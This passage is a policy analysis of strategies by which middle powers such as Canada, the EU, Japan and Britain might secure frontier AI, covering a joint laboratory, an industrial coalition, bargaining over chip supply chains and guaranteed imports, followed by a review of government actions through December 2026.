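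This leaves out what allies faced in 2026, when American restrictions came and went within weeks and some customers got models before others. A weaker model of their own would have kept hospitals and ministries working during a gap in access. Leicht recommends one for roughly this purpose in *Import Imperatives*, an essay on buying AI from abroad. Such a model could be a good fallback and still be worth far less than $500 billion.

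### A narrower effort in industry

Brookings proposed "modular sovereignty", in which countries would pool only what requires scale, such as large training runs and testing, and build their own applications. They would concentrate on AI for machines and infrastructure, including railways, power grids, hospitals and ports, where American companies are less established than in chatbots. China is already strong in this field, with 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, so the coalition would compete where customers care more about who controls a system than about its price.

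The plan would start with Noetra, a new Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. Manufacturers could help train shared models without sending their raw data off-site. South Korea would add memory chips and its own models, and Europe would add money and large industrial customers.

The coalition's main tool would be government purchasing. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. One per cent of that would be €20 billion a year, compared with up to €10 billion of public money for the gigafactories. If governments promised part of their spending to members' suppliers, those suppliers could borrow against the contracts, as Airbus did with its first orders. But much of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, and international trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular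 suppliers. Brookings proposes using the national security exceptions to those rules aggressively.

The plan would work only if governments bought from one another even when a national company wanted the contract. Members would have access to shared computing power and models only while they kept contributing, and a supermajority would approve large allocations so that no single country could block them. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, is a warning because it spent years on standards and pilot projects with little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product.

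The narrower plan reduces the technical difficulty more than the cost. Brookings still expected it to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible public sources could provide only tens of billions. The plan also leaves middle powers dependent on American chips. Noetra, whose robotics model is not due until around 2030, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors.

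### Bargaining with the chip supply chain

A middle power that cannot build a frontier model may still make something that every frontier developer needs. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, silicon wafers and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Under the bargaining strategy, they would use this leverage to get models or chips.

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues judged plans by how they would fare in four possible futures. The futures differ in how fast AI improves and in the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open ones. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access. A country with a place in the supply chain could then make a cut-off damaging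 for the United States. Winter-Levy and colleagues thought this leverage would be valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI posed the greatest danger to middle powers.

This gives bargaining an advantage over a joint laboratory, which would be a waste of money if open models caught up. But chokepoints take a long time to create. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors decades before AI developers needed its factories, so a country without a strong position today may not get one in time.

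The leverage works only if American companies cannot quickly replace the supplier and Washington believes the supplier would really stop selling. Several governments would have to act together, because otherwise the United States could make a separate deal with one of them. Leicht would use the leverage as a "coercion shield" for the joint laboratory. If Washington blocked the laboratory's access to chips, members would restrict the machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips that American AI depends on. Nvidia would then lose a customer and its own supplies, which would give it a strong reason to lobby for the laboratory.

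The shield looks weaker given who is likely to join. The European Union has ASML, and Australia and Canada have minerals, but the memory makers and many of the specialist materials firms are in South Korea and Japan, which Leicht does not expect to join. A ban on Nvidia's exports would also stop deliveries to the laboratory at once, whereas a halt to ASML's exports would do harm more slowly, because chip factories could keep using the lithography machines they already have. ASML also depends on American technology, so Washington could retaliate against the company.

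Brookings opposed using these supplies as a threat because doing so would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It preferred to make mutual dependence more visible, so that each side would have a reason to show restraint. It still expected Washington to react to a middle-power coalition. The United States might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the rules in cloud contracts, use tariff powers over semiconductors or pressure allies through their defence ties.

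A draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, reported by Reuters in August, said that commitment to Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings pointed out that the wording did not mention China and could cover a coalition of Europeans, Japanese and Koreans. If Washington read it that way, governments might have to risk their place in Pax Silica before their own coalition had produced anything.

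### Guaranteed imports

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argued that middle powers need the best AI but should stop trying to make it. Their companies compete with firms that use frontier models, and their security services face attackers who may be using good ones. But the data centres they plan would at best bring them to where the United States was a year earlier.

Most countries now import AI through ordinary subscriptions, direct connections to developers' models, or downloads of open-weight models. These give buyers little assurance, since companies can change their terms and developers may stop releasing open models. Leicht wanted governments to negotiate long-term agreements covering their whole economies, including the compute-for-access deals he also proposed in his 80,000 Hours interview. The agreements would need to address three risks.

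| Risk | What the supplier might do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High prices | Raise fees or sell a weaker version | Systems that can switch between suppliers |
| Shortage | Keep scarce computing power for its own training or for customers at home | Contracts with operators in several countries, and some domestic data centres |
| Cut-off | End the service altogether | Secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a close ally's model as a fallback |

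Leicht argued that a country worried only about prices does not need its own model, and that a clause about fees does little for a country that fears being cut off. The risk of a shortage is easy to overlook, but a government cannot store AI services as it can oil or spare parts. It needs working chips and a model every day.

Importing frontier AI makes the most sense if the gains from AI go mainly to those who use it well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) took this view and argued that middle powers could lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Money saved by not training models could pay for better hospital records or for retraining civil servants. A national AI company can hinder adoption, because a government that has invested in one may push its own offices to use inferior products and may wait years before admitting that the company will not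 reach the frontier.

The strategy's weak point is that the supplier's government can cut off access outright. Leicht called this a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporter's reputation, but the United States did it anyway in June 2026, apparently with little thought for its allies. A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI could provide compensation or require notice, but it could not override an American export order. The strategy therefore depends on Washington valuing its exports enough not to restrict them, or on the buyer having a fallback good enough to use until access returns.

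Importing and bargaining can support each other, since a country with something to withhold will get better terms. A joint laboratory fits less well with either because it would use up the same leverage and money. *The Moonshot* itself ends by predicting that governments will manage their dependence rather than pay to end it.

### What governments had done by December 2026

By early December, no group of middle powers appears to have funded a joint frontier model on a scale close to the one Leicht described. Canada and the European Union had gone furthest towards sharing resources. On 30 October they launched an "Alliance for the Future", and their *Joint Statement* (2026) said the relationship rested on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The alliance covers much more than AI, including defence and supply chains.

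On the same day, Canada became the 39th participating state of EuroHPC, Europe's public supercomputing body (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply to use JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI processors (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026). Canada is also spending C$890 million on its own public AI supercomputer, which it may later connect to the European network. These arrangements do pool computing power, which is useful for universities and small companies, but the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan are 125 times as many as JUPITER has.

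Canada had meanwhile chosen a national champion with European ties. In September the Toronto company Cohere agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). On 29 October the government committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, alongside investors that included Germany's Schwarz Group (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). Nvidia, the American company that supplies the chips, also invested, so it will own part of a firm meant to reduce dependence on America.

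Canada's stake in Cohere is worth about US$1.14 billion, as converted in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026). The stake, the Canadian supercomputer and the most that European governments have offered for gigafactories add up to roughly $13 billion of public money. That is less than 3 per cent of Leicht's $500 billion, and the three programmes do not share a budget or a plan for a model.

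Governments moved faster on safety and security, where cooperation costs less. On 21 September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed it. The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) presented it as a shared commitment to AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Anthropic and OpenAI joined it along with Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). American companies' support makes the call more relevant to frontier models, but it cannot protect the other signatories from an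 order by the American government.

Britain has worked mainly through agreements with one country at a time. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), agreed in October, provides for regular exchanges on model capabilities and risks. The two countries may share the most sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes the United States. In November, Britain and Norway agreed to "explore" working together on computing, defence and testing, but their statement creates no legal obligations (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

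Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Britain's testing institute gives it knowledge that others want. It is less clear what Britain would contribute to a joint laboratory, because its industrial electricity is expensive and 80 per cent of its operating data-centre capacity is in London, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in July. Britain also has more to lose than most from a quarrel with the United States, which had only recently dropped its objection to British officials testing new American models first.

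Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Burnham has promised to make AI central to it. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use the presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of powerful AI, and thinks it will need both American and Chinese support.
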